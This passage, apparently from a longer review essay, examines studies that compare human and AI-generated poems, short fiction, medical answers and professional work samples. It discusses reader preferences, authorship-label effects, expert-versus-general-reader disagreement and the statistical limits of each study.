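Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English. If a modern reader says they don't make sense, that is because English has changed, and it would be strange to count that in ChatGPT's favor. These are only four poems in fifty, but most of the others have a similar problem, because the poets wrote for readers who shared their references and were willing to read a poem twice, while ChatGPT wrote in very plain modern English.

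The Reddit users' TL;DRs had a similar disadvantage, though they were written casually and these poems were not. A canonical poem sets a high standard of skill, but it is a poor example of what a capable person writes to please someone who rarely reads poetry.

The selection of poems may also have lowered the poets' ratings. Avoiding their most popular work was sensible, because readers would have recognised it. But poems usually become popular because many people like them, so this probably removed some of the poems that would have scored best. ChatGPT's poems were not filtered for or against popular appeal. Davis suspects that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better with these readers. That would be easy to test, but a better test would be to pay living poets to write short poems for this audience, with the same instructions as the model.

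Old language doesn't fully explain the preference, because raters also preferred the model's stanzas to modern Czech poems. But the Czech poets were writing for a poetry magazine, whose readers aren't typical of the general public either.

### Earlier programs and more practised readers

Readers mistook machine-written poems for human ones well before they preferred them. Marklová and colleagues review a 2017 experiment in which readers judged 53.8% of a small neural network's poems to be human-written, although human poems scored slightly higher for emotion, form and readability. In a 2018 test of the program Deepspeare, crowd workers correctly distinguished its poems from human ones 53% of the time. The program's poems were better in rhyme and metre, but the human poems were again more readable and moving.

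Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink (2021) ran two experiments with poems by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) outlines them under the title *AI vs. Maya Angelou*. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the machine's poems, how confident they were, and which poems they preferred. In this and other GPT-2 studies, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 66%, and readers generally rated the human poems higher. Köbis and Mossink also compared GPT-2 poems that a person had helped to choose with unscreened ones. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) stresses how hard readers found it to spot the poems chosen with human help, though the review by Marklová and colleagues describes the differences between the two kinds as small.

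In 2017 and 2018, human poems scored as easier to read than generated ones, and readers liked them better or about as well. By 2024 the imitations seem to have been easier to read, and readers preferred them. The studies used different poems and different kinds of human poet, so this is only a hint that ease of reading drives the preference.

It is unclear whether people who know poetry would choose differently. In the 2024 study, participants with more experience of poetry were no better at guessing the author, and the Czech researchers found the same, but neither group included many experts. *Creating a digital poet* used readers who were closer to experts, 32 humanities students and 18 graduates, and they could barely tell model poems from human ones. However, its model had been through a long workshop, and 150 judgments for each kind of poem are too few to rule out a difference of ten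 percentage points.

Those readers judged only who had written each poem, so the result shows whether they could tell the difference but not which poems they preferred. Researchers have asked both trained writers and general readers which fiction they prefer, and the two groups disagree.

Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, had newer open models imitate 11 living writers, showing each model two of a writer's poems before each imitation. Excluding very common words, the writers used 13,574 different words in about 105,000, while GPT-OSS-120B used only 6,818 in about 145,000 when imitating them. Its poems therefore repeat many of the same words. Davis likewise found the sameness of ChatGPT's poems most obvious when he looked at the whole collection. A participant who reads ten poems in one sitting has much less chance to notice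 it.

### Preferred, and plainly the machine's

The poetry studies suggest that readers take what they like for human work. A later experiment found the opposite. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected answers people had posted on the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and had language models answer the same questions. A hundred university students compared 134 pairs, each with one real answer and one that a model wrote without examples to imitate. For each pair, they said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse.

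By majority vote, students judged the model's answer less human in 93.3% of pairs but preferred it in 60.4%. The published percentages imply that in 74 of the 134 pairs, most students identified the real user's answer but preferred the model's.

The 95% confidence interval for the preference figure runs from 52.0% to 68.3%, so the lead could be small. The researchers drew the real answers from all four levels of popularity among the replies to a question, including the lowest, rather than choosing only strong ones. They acknowledge that answering both questions on the same page may have influenced the students' choices.

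One likely reason students recognised machine writing here, while the poetry readers tended to mistake machine poems for human ones and vice versa, is that by 2026 the students had read many chatbot answers and knew the style, which is complete, orderly and heavily explained. Most participants in the poetry study had little experience of any poetry, so they had to guess what a machine's poem would be like, and they guessed that it wouldn't make sense.

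Readers also seem to mind less when they suspect a machine wrote an answer than when they suspect it wrote a poem. The Czech readers gave low marks to stanzas they attributed to a machine, while these students endorsed answers they had just identified as the less human ones. People may want a poem to be written by a person and an answer mainly to be useful, though no single study has compared poems with answers.

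Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also tested answers from models that had seen a real user's answer as an example. These answers looked human in 25.4% of pairs, up from 6.7%, but their preference rate hardly changed, at 63.4%. If students had been choosing the answers that seemed most human, the preference rate should have risen much more.

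## Short fiction, 2025 and 2026: general readers and trained writers disagree

Most of the people who preferred ChatGPT's poems seldom read poetry, and the poetry studies included too few experts to show what trained readers would have preferred. In October 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked both kinds of reader to compare short passages of literary prose by people and models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, 28 readers from American graduate writing programmes strongly preferred the human-written passages, while 516 college-educated general readers thought the models' passages were slightly better written. After the researchers trained a model on each author's books, both groups preferred the model's passages.

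### One assignment for writers and models

Each assignment was to imitate one of 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words, using 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write. In the summary for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, for example, a character called Ifemelu, emboldened by white wine, tells a liberal audience at a dinner party what it is like to be Black in America and to date a white person. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, got the same assignments.

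That made 150 pairs of passages. Readers judged which passage in each pair was better written and which came closer to the famous author's style. For each question, three trained readers and 19 general readers judged every pair.

Because the study's odds ratios (OR) are squares of the ordinary odds, the share $p$ of pairs in which readers choose the model's passage is

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

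For quality, the trained readers' 0.13 therefore means that they chose the model about 27% of the time, and the general readers' 1.82 means about 57%. These odds come from a fitted statistical model, so they may not exactly match a raw count of choices. But the conversion reproduces the four win probabilities the paper gives for its fine-tuned models. The 57% is also consistent with the paper's finding that general readers chose the prompted models in 50% to 62% of quality trials, depending on the model.

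| | Trained: odds ratio | Trained: chose model | General: odds ratio | General: chose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The paper describes trained readers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human text over the prompted models' text, but they chose the human text a little under three times as often. That is still a big lead. For quality, the 95% interval for the models' share of choices is roughly 20% to 35%, well below an even split.

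The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. If they could recognise the machine's passages, they had some reason to favour the human ones, which came from writers with the same kind of training. Recognising the machine's passages may not have been hard, since the detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written.

### Training a model on an author's books

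The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to write the author's passages from the descriptions. The training data excluded the original version of the scene that the model would later have to write.

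This is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by exceptional writers. It bears on how well a model would do by imitating good texts instead of casual ones, which the 2020 Reddit study left open. The fine-tuned model did much better than a prompted one, and trained readers now chose its passage 58% of the time on quality and 74% on style. The amount an author had written made no visible difference, although the researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tony Tulathimutte. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81 per author.

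Among trained readers, the fine-tuned models' lead on quality is modest, with an interval from about 52% to 63%. It is also based on only 30 model passages. Each model wrote one, and the researchers paired it with all three human versions. They generated a new passage when the first left out required content or repeated the author's text, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing. This light editing may have raised the quality scores slightly.

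The paper also reports that the fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. That figure pools the two groups, with seven general readers for every trained writer, so it mostly reflects the general readers' preferences.

Pangram flagged only 3% of passages from the fine-tuned models as machine-written. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram scored as more machine-like, but this penalty largely disappeared afterwards. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%, so most of the link came from something other than these features.

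The fine-tuned passages shared few word sequences with the authors' originals, scoring from 0.16 to 0.23 on ROUGE-L. Most readers saw a resemblance, but little of it would have shown up in an overlap metric.

### Agreement among readers

For the quality of prompted passages, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If kappa was calculated from choices of "model" or "human", two trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs, compared with the 61% expected by chance given their shared preference for human text. Two general readers agreed on about 55%, barely above the 51% expected by chance.

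That low figure doesn't make the general readers' average unreliable. They made 2,850 judgments of quality, and a 57% preference over that many is very unlikely to be luck. A panel's average is also steadier than any member's opinion. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in testing theory, estimates the reliability of the average of $k$ readers from the agreement $\kappa$ between individual readers:

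$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a panel reliability of 0.62 for 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08, and 0.68 for three trained readers with a kappa of 0.41. A new panel of 19 general readers should therefore reproduce the original general panel's verdicts almost as well as a new panel of three trained readers would reproduce the original trained panel's.

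Low agreement makes the average a poor guide to what any particular person will like, but it doesn't show why people differ. Their tastes may vary, many pairs may be closely matched, or some readers may not be paying attention. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to limit inattention by asking for two or three sentences of reasons with each choice and by excluding people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. They had expected more disagreement among general readers because their literary tastes are diverse.

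### Three pairs of stories, or a hundred

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published a larger experiment with general readers in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. In the experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT (Arab 48, *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب*, 2026). Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). *Bot or not*, a preprint that appears to be an earlier version of the paper, reports the same preference among 1,498 adults.

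ChatGPT may have had an advantage over the human writers. *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (新京报, The Beijing News, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generated its three stories from the three human ones. Arab 48 reports only that the stories had similar themes, which would have helped ChatGPT less. If ChatGPT did work from finished stories, the result shows that it can rework a person's story into one that readers like better, which is easier than inventing one.

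The number of stories is a bigger problem. With about 280 readers for each, the six average ratings should be precise. But a claim about ChatGPT's fiction in general depends on how much stories vary, and there were only three on each side. Suppose people and ChatGPT write equally well on average, so that either is equally likely to win any given pair. All three pairs would still favour the same side one time in four. If $s$ is the standard deviation of appeal among stories from one source, the difference between two averages of three stories has a standard error of at least

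$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s$$

Adding stories reduces this, but recruiting more readers doesn't. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about ChatGPT and human writers in general than you would expect from its 1,682 participants.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used many stories with few readers each. A hundred German students each had 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words, as entertaining as possible, on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote a story on each of the same subjects. Each of 380 people then read one of the 200 stories.

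Those readers were less absorbed by ChatGPT's stories than by the students', but found the two sets similarly novel and entertaining. The Villanova readers, by contrast, found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing.

ChatGPT may have improved after 2023, but readers had preferred poems by the same model, GPT-3.5, to those of famous poets, so an older model doesn't always lose to human writers. The two fiction experiments also used different languages and different kinds of human writer. The German result is less likely to depend on a few unusual stories, though it applies only to short pieces that students wrote in a laboratory for course credit.

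Appel and colleagues attribute the difference in absorption to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns, which help readers follow a character's point of view. They based this explanation on a statistical analysis of the finished stories and did not test whether adding pronouns to a story made it more absorbing. The students' stories were also substantially longer than ChatGPT's, which may have given readers more to be absorbed in.

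### Published authors in small tests

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 volunteers at a public library three stories to read without telling them that any came from a machine. One was "L'incosciente", published in 1954 by the major Italian author Alberto Moravia, and the other two were GPT-4o's imitations of its plot and style. The 18 people who rated all three gave the imitations averages of 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10 and Moravia's story 6.83.

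With so few readers and standard deviations of about two points, gaps of 0.5 and 0.6 could easily be due to chance. The imitations received 16 of the 22 first places (some readers had ties), but two of the three stories were imitations, so readers choosing at random would have given them about 15. The experiment took place in the researcher's home town, and at least two participants knew that he studied machine-written text. It is not good evidence that readers prefer GPT-4o to Moravia, but these readers did not clearly prefer Moravia either.

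The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog in August 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words each. The human writers included Robin Hobb and Lawrence himself. PC Gamer reports in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* that readers preferred the machine-written stories. The participants were self-selected, and Lawrence (2025) counted about 3,000 votes on who had written the first story but only 1,129 on a later question. He also thinks that his followers like novels and rate short stories lower, and that a good story is harder to tell in fewer words. The novelists were therefore competing at a length few of their readers know them for.

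Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the machine's text. The sample was large but self-selected, and the lead is small enough that a different choice of passages could remove it.

### The same text under two names

Chakrabarty's readers didn't know who wrote the texts they read. In the Villanova experiment, every reader saw a label naming a person or ChatGPT as the author, and the label was often false. Readers rated stories about 3% higher when the label named a person, regardless of who had written them.

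The experiment can therefore separate the effect of the text from that of the label. We can set the rating of a human story labelled as ChatGPT's at 100 and assume the reported percentages are additive.

| Quality rating (illustration) | Labelled ChatGPT | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT story | 106 | 109 |

ChatGPT's stories lead 106 to 103 with true labels and 109 to 100 with swapped labels. They lead in both cases because the difference between the texts is larger than the effect of the labels.

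When readers only slightly prefer one text, a label can reverse their preference. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people each compared the two versions in five styles and chose the one that better matched each style.

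People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time, significantly more than half. People who read the same texts with the true labels chose it 47.8% of the time, a slight lead for Queneau that was not distinguishable from a tie. When the labels were swapped, the figure was 61.5%. Whether a researcher reported a win for GPT-4 would therefore depend on whether raters saw the true labels.

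The labels moved choices by six to eight percentage points in either direction. If they had the same effect on Chakrabarty's passages, revealing authorship would eliminate the general readers' 57% preference for prompted models, but not their 70% preference for fine-tuned ones. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The human label also named Queneau, so his fame may have contributed to the effect. Haverals and Martin found the same bias with plainer labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on language models.

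The 13 models that acted as LLM judges were even more sensitive to labels than people were. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to compare a model's text with a human reference should therefore hide which is which.

### What lowers the ratings, and what it costs

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tried to find a situation in which labeling writing as AI-generated didn't affect how people judged it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes their sixteen experiments, which involved 27,491 people. Each experiment compared reactions to the same writing when people were told different things about its origin.

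Five experiments varied the writing, including its form (poems and prose), narrator, emotional tone and subject (aliens, animals and robots). Another asked some people to judge the text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. In five more, participants read articles about machines' abilities or emotional skills, or the researchers gave the program a name and a gender. Two tested whether the label produced mixed feelings instead of plain dislike. In the last three, the researchers said a person had written the story using a machine as a tool, and they included prize-winning stories that people had actually written.

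None of this reliably reduced the penalty. Calling the story a collaboration lowered ratings as much as saying a machine had written it alone. Berg, quoted by Michigan Ross, calls the penalty "sticky". Appel and colleagues cite a partial exception, an earlier experiment in which a machine label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day but had a smaller effect on science fiction.

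Of the explanations that Raj and his co-authors measured, perceived authenticity best accounted for the lower ratings. Readers rated the stories as less authentic when they thought a machine had written them. This may be why they liked the stories less, although disliking a story may also lead readers to rate it as less authentic. Raj also points out that the experiments can't show whether machine-written stories are any good, because the text never changed.

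Lower ratings may not lead people to act differently. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the first part. The researchers let half believe that Brown had written it and told the other half that ChatGPT had. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer.

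People who knew ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, and the average time they were willing to work differed by only 0.04 minutes. Both groups also spent about the same time reading. Even the 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label.

Abel and Johnson conclude that people's professed bias against machine writing may not affect what they pay, but their figures don't rule out a small effect. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If that relationship held, a 0.28 standard deviation fall in ratings would lower the offer by only about 1.3 cents. The reported p-value of 0.86 for the 0.2-cent difference implies a standard error of roughly 1.1 cents, so the experiment could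 easily have missed a drop that small in offers. Participants had also already read half the story, whereas a bookshop customer who sees the label first may never start reading.

A blind test is the right way to check a claim that a model writes better prose. A test of which books people will choose needs to show readers the author's name, since part of what they value may be that a person wrote the story. Weisberg offers this explanation for the label effect in her own experiment.

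### Better perception or different taste

General readers chose the prompted models' writing 57% of the time, with an interval from about 55% to 59%, while trained readers chose it 27% of the time. Neither group saw labels, so labels can't explain the disagreement. If general readers had applied the same standards less carefully, their choices should only have moved from 27% towards an even split. Either the general readers wanted something different from the writing, or something about the models' prose regularly misled them.

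The instructions told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and defined fluency as "natural and smooth writing", which may have encouraged general readers to reward smooth prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that general readers may focus on grammar, clarity and flow. The trained readers saw the same instructions but seem to have also applied other standards from their training.

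The trained readers probably noticed more about style than the general readers did. The style question gave readers the famous author's passage to compare against, so their answers depended less on taste. With prompted models, general readers split evenly between the model and human imitations, while trained readers clearly favoured the human ones. General readers could judge style to some extent, since they chose the fine-tuned models 80% of the time, but they seem to have missed subtler mismatches.

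The best evidence that trained readers perceived real differences in quality comes from the fine-tuned passages. Their agreement rose to a kappa of 0.67 there, although their overall preference was close to even. Two trained readers would pick the same passage in about 84% of pairs. Because they sometimes agreed on the model's passage and sometimes on the person's, they must have shared a standard for judging the passages rather than spotting the machine's and voting against it.

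But a shared standard isn't necessarily correct. People who attend similar writing programmes learn to admire similar things, so they would agree with each other even if those things were only a fashion.

The texts certainly differ in ways that readers may be responding to. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a University of Maryland and Google DeepMind study of more than 50,000 machine-written stories. In the study, these stories over-explained their themes and favoured tidy plots with a single thread, while human stories left the characters' choices more morally ambiguous and handled time in more complicated ways. Over-explaining is probably a fault, but plenty of readers want a tidy plot and aren't wrong to enjoy it, though the headline treats both traits as faults.

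Other faults don't depend on taste. Farrell's two ChatGPT stories contained grammatical errors and phrasing influenced by English, which translation students and professional translators had pointed out in earlier experiments. None of the library readers mentioned them. This shows that people can enjoy a story without noticing its faults. It doesn't prove that the earlier participants were better readers, because they had been looking for signs of machine writing.

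Clichés are harder to judge, because whether a phrase is stale depends on what the reader has read before. A general reader may reasonably find an image that models often use fresh the first time, while a writing student who has seen it many times will find it grating. In follow-up tests to the Villanova experiment, 905 people tried to say which of two stories ChatGPT had written. They were right about 40% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, but Digital Trends reports that people who were more familiar with AI systems did noticeably better. Familiarity might also change what people like.

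None of these studies tested that, but a test would be simple. General readers could compare a few pairs of passages, read twenty more passages by the same model, and then compare new pairs. If they chose the human passages more often the second time, the trained readers had mainly been noticing repetition that general readers hadn't yet had the chance to see. If they could point out the model's habits and still preferred its prose, the disagreement would be about taste.

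## Answers and documents by professionals, judged by professionals

Trained readers of fiction preferred human writing when the models had only a prompt to work from, but health professionals preferred the model's work in the best-known medical study. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) reports that they chose ChatGPT's answers over physicians' answers in 78.6% of comparisons. The physicians had written their answers hastily on Reddit, though, and the results look quite different when the human work is more careful.

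### Free advice on Reddit

On the forum r/AskDocs, volunteers answer medical questions, and moderators verify the credentials of health professionals. Ayers and colleagues randomly drew 195 questions from October 2022 that a verified physician had answered. That December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it the same questions. Three members of a team of five licensed health professionals judged the answers to each question without knowing who had written which.

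One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three sentences, saying that it sounded fine and that one should always flush the eye, and giving Poison Control's phone number. ChatGPT sympathised, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes and described the symptoms that would need a doctor. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer.

An unpaid reply to a stranger is arguably a weak standard. The volunteers had no medical record and didn't know that anyone would score their replies, and many probably just wanted to tell the person whether to worry. Their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's.

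Length was also a confounder in the 2020 Reddit summaries, but there the researchers could estimate the result at equal length. Ayers and colleagues looked at the longer physician replies separately. ChatGPT's share fell to 71.4% against replies above the median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Even the longest quarter was much shorter than ChatGPT's answers. Those replies averaged at most about 175 words, and probably far fewer, given the quartiles in the paper and the overall mean of 52 words. We don't know which answers evaluators would prefer at equal length, but ChatGPT's lead would probably be smaller.

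The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* partly addresses this concern, since a large sample of online participants also rated chatbot answers higher than physicians' for quality and empathy. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that carried a physician's name, so the label effect found with fiction also appears here. Neither study provides much evidence about accuracy. Ayers and colleagues had nobody check the answers specifically for errors, and left evaluators to consider accuracy in their overall judgments.

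### Scores against a checklist

The evaluators also rated each answer's quality and empathy from 1 to 5, and in some of the published examples the ratings don't match the evaluators' choices. For a question about someone who had run into a metal bar and hit their head, the physician's list of warning signs scored higher for quality than ChatGPT's answer (4.67 versus 4.33), but all three evaluators chose ChatGPT's. For a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT's answer scored higher on both quality and empathy, but two of the three chose the physician's.

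Scoring with a rubric is even less like stating a preference, because a rater checks one text at a time against a list of requirements. Suppose a rubric for the bleach question gives a point for each of ten pieces of advice. The physician's three sentences might get 3 and a full page might get 9, even if a frightened person would do better with the three sentences. The score depends on what the rubric's writers thought to include, and a longer answer has more chances to cover it. But a rubric can show that both texts are bad, or that both are good, which a forced choice can't.

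That makes rubrics useful for judging the reference answers themselves. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* used a rubric with ten domains, including empathy and recognising uncertainty, to rate answers to health questions on Reddit. More than 90% of the ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable in nine of the ten domains. At least 45% of the ratings for replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians were unfavourable in nine of the ten. The raters thought a large share of the human replies were poor in their own right, which supports the objection to using them as a benchmark for physicians.

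### The same chatbot against a hospital's drug advice

Hannover Medical School runs a service that advises doctors about drugs. Physicians and pharmacists draft each answer, and a senior physician has to approve it before it goes out. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 consecutive queries from 2023 to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, the same generation of model that had beaten the Reddit volunteers. Three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years' experience compared the answers. They preferred the service's answer in 97% to 100% of cases, even though it was shorter.

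Two other studies fall in between. Doctors wrote their human answers but, judging by their results, without the Hannover service's approval step.

| Human answers | Share choosing ChatGPT over the human |
|---|---|
| Volunteer physicians on Reddit | 78.6% |
| Doctors on inflammatory bowel disease | 48.4% |
| Physicians on autism, in Chinese | 43% |
| Hannover's approved drug advice | 0% to 3% |

The bowel disease figure comes from *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, whose 1,578 evaluations show no significant preference. The autism figure is calculated from *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, in which evaluators chose among three answers. They picked the physician's 336 times, ChatGPT's 250 times and that of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 131 times. Physicians received 47% of all choices, or 57% to ChatGPT's 43% if ERNIE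 Bot is excluded.

The differences in the table may not come only from how hard the humans tried, because the questions also got harder. Nearly all the Hannover queries concerned a particular patient, and the researchers entered them in the original German without explaining the medical abbreviations. GPT-3.5 may not have been able to handle them. The blinding also failed, because the evaluators, who were again co-authors, recognised nearly all the chatbot's answers. Still, all three found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers, which is harder to attribute to a dislike of its style. The study doesn't show how current models would perform, since GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper came out.

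### Clinical summaries, with the errors counted

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) made a stronger claim for models in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). They had ten physicians compare GPT-4's summaries with human ones. The tasks were condensing a radiologist's findings into a short conclusion, reducing a patient's rambling message to one question, and turning a hospital progress note into a list of medical problems. Doctors had written the radiology conclusions and problem lists during routine care, and a small group of medical experts had written the short questions for research.

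GPT-4's prompt included an instruction and human-written examples, which the researchers picked because their source texts resembled the new one. In blind comparisons, the physicians judged which summary was more complete, which contained less false information and which contained less unimportant information. They rated the two equivalent in 45% of cases, GPT-4's better in 36% and the human's better in 19%. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 65% of the time, so "outperform" is fair, though ties were the most common verdict. Length can't explain the result here, because the two sets of summaries were within three tokens of each other on average in every task.

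The researchers also counted fabricated information, in three categories.

| Share of summaries with the error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Gets a stated fact wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Adds something the source doesn't support | 5% | 12% |

Some of the human errors are beyond dispute, such as a radiology summary that confused left and right. But the comparison in the last row, where the gap is largest, is unfair to the doctors, just as checking news summaries against the article alone was unfair to journalists. A radiologist has seen the scan, and a doctor listing a patient's problems has usually met the patient, while GPT-4 had only the text. In one case, a doctor's problem list included a urinary tract infection that the note didn't mention. A physician judging the pair thought the model had made it up, and Van Veen and colleagues classify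 it as a human hallucination. The doctor may have made it up, or may have known about it from elsewhere in the patient's record.

When two summaries differed in completeness or correctness, the team asked what might happen if a clinic used the worse one. The estimated likelihood of harm was 14% for the human summaries and 12% for GPT-4's. This small difference is based on 71 radiology and progress-note cases, with all the others assumed harmless.

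*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies in the field and disputes the headline claim of Van Veen and colleagues. By the review's own count, though, Van Veen's study was one of the better ones. Only six of the 20 studies with human judges reported blinding them, and only Van Veen's examined the risk to patients. The review is more persuasive about scope. Half the studies, including Van Veen's, drew on records from a single Boston hospital, and very few tested summarising many documents written over months, which doctors often have to do. GPT-4's sources in Van Veen's study were short, at about 1,000 tokens for a progress note and far fewer for the rest. In the 2026 summarisation study, the human advantage was smallest on short sources.

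### Work samples from 44 occupations

OpenAI extended the comparison beyond medicine in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure models on work that people are paid to do. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These are the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks are mostly digital.

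They then recruited people from those occupations, who had at least four years' experience and averaged 14, and had them build tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's deliverable, which might be a legal document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use 220 of them, five per occupation. The median task in that subset takes a professional five hours.

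This is a much better human standard than a forum reply. The professionals were experienced, OpenAI paid them well, and they were doing their own kind of work. If anything, the set-up favoured them slightly, because the person who produced each deliverable knew exactly what the request was after.

Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score rests on nearly 2,000 judgments. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models overused dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

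### What "wins or ties" adds up to

The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the model's work better than the human's or as good, so a tie counts as a win for the model. If experts prefer the model in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer the human in 40 and call 20 a tie, the model scores 60% even though the two are level. If there are any ties, a score of 50% means that experts preferred the human's work more often than the model's.

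Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in 2025, scored 47.6%, counting wins and ties. Experts preferred the human deliverable in the other 52.4%, so the professionals were ahead even with ties counted for the model. The paper also says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit the 47.6%. A table gives GPT-5 a "win rate" of 39.0%, and the paper defines "win rate" as the share of model deliverables rated *better*. But CoinGeek reported at the time that GPT-5's wins and draws together came to 38.8%, so the 39.0% almost certainly includes ties as well.

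Appearance mattered a good deal. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy and Claude on formatting and layout. Claude came out well ahead overall. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its files as images before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients care how a document looks, so experts reasonably counted this, but a higher score may not come from better professional judgment.

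### Later scores, and who reports them

Scores have since risen considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the developer's own figures and again count wins and ties together. GPT-5.5's score means the human deliverable won only 15.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless roughly 70% or more of comparisons were ties.

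In September, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) reported newer results on an adapted version of the test, GDPval-AA v2. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the standard Elo scale means that Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. Astra also took far fewer steps per task (24 against 45), which may explain its lower score. These results don't show how often either model beats a professional, so the claim that models now usually match or beat professionals on these tasks is supported only by OpenAI's own statements.

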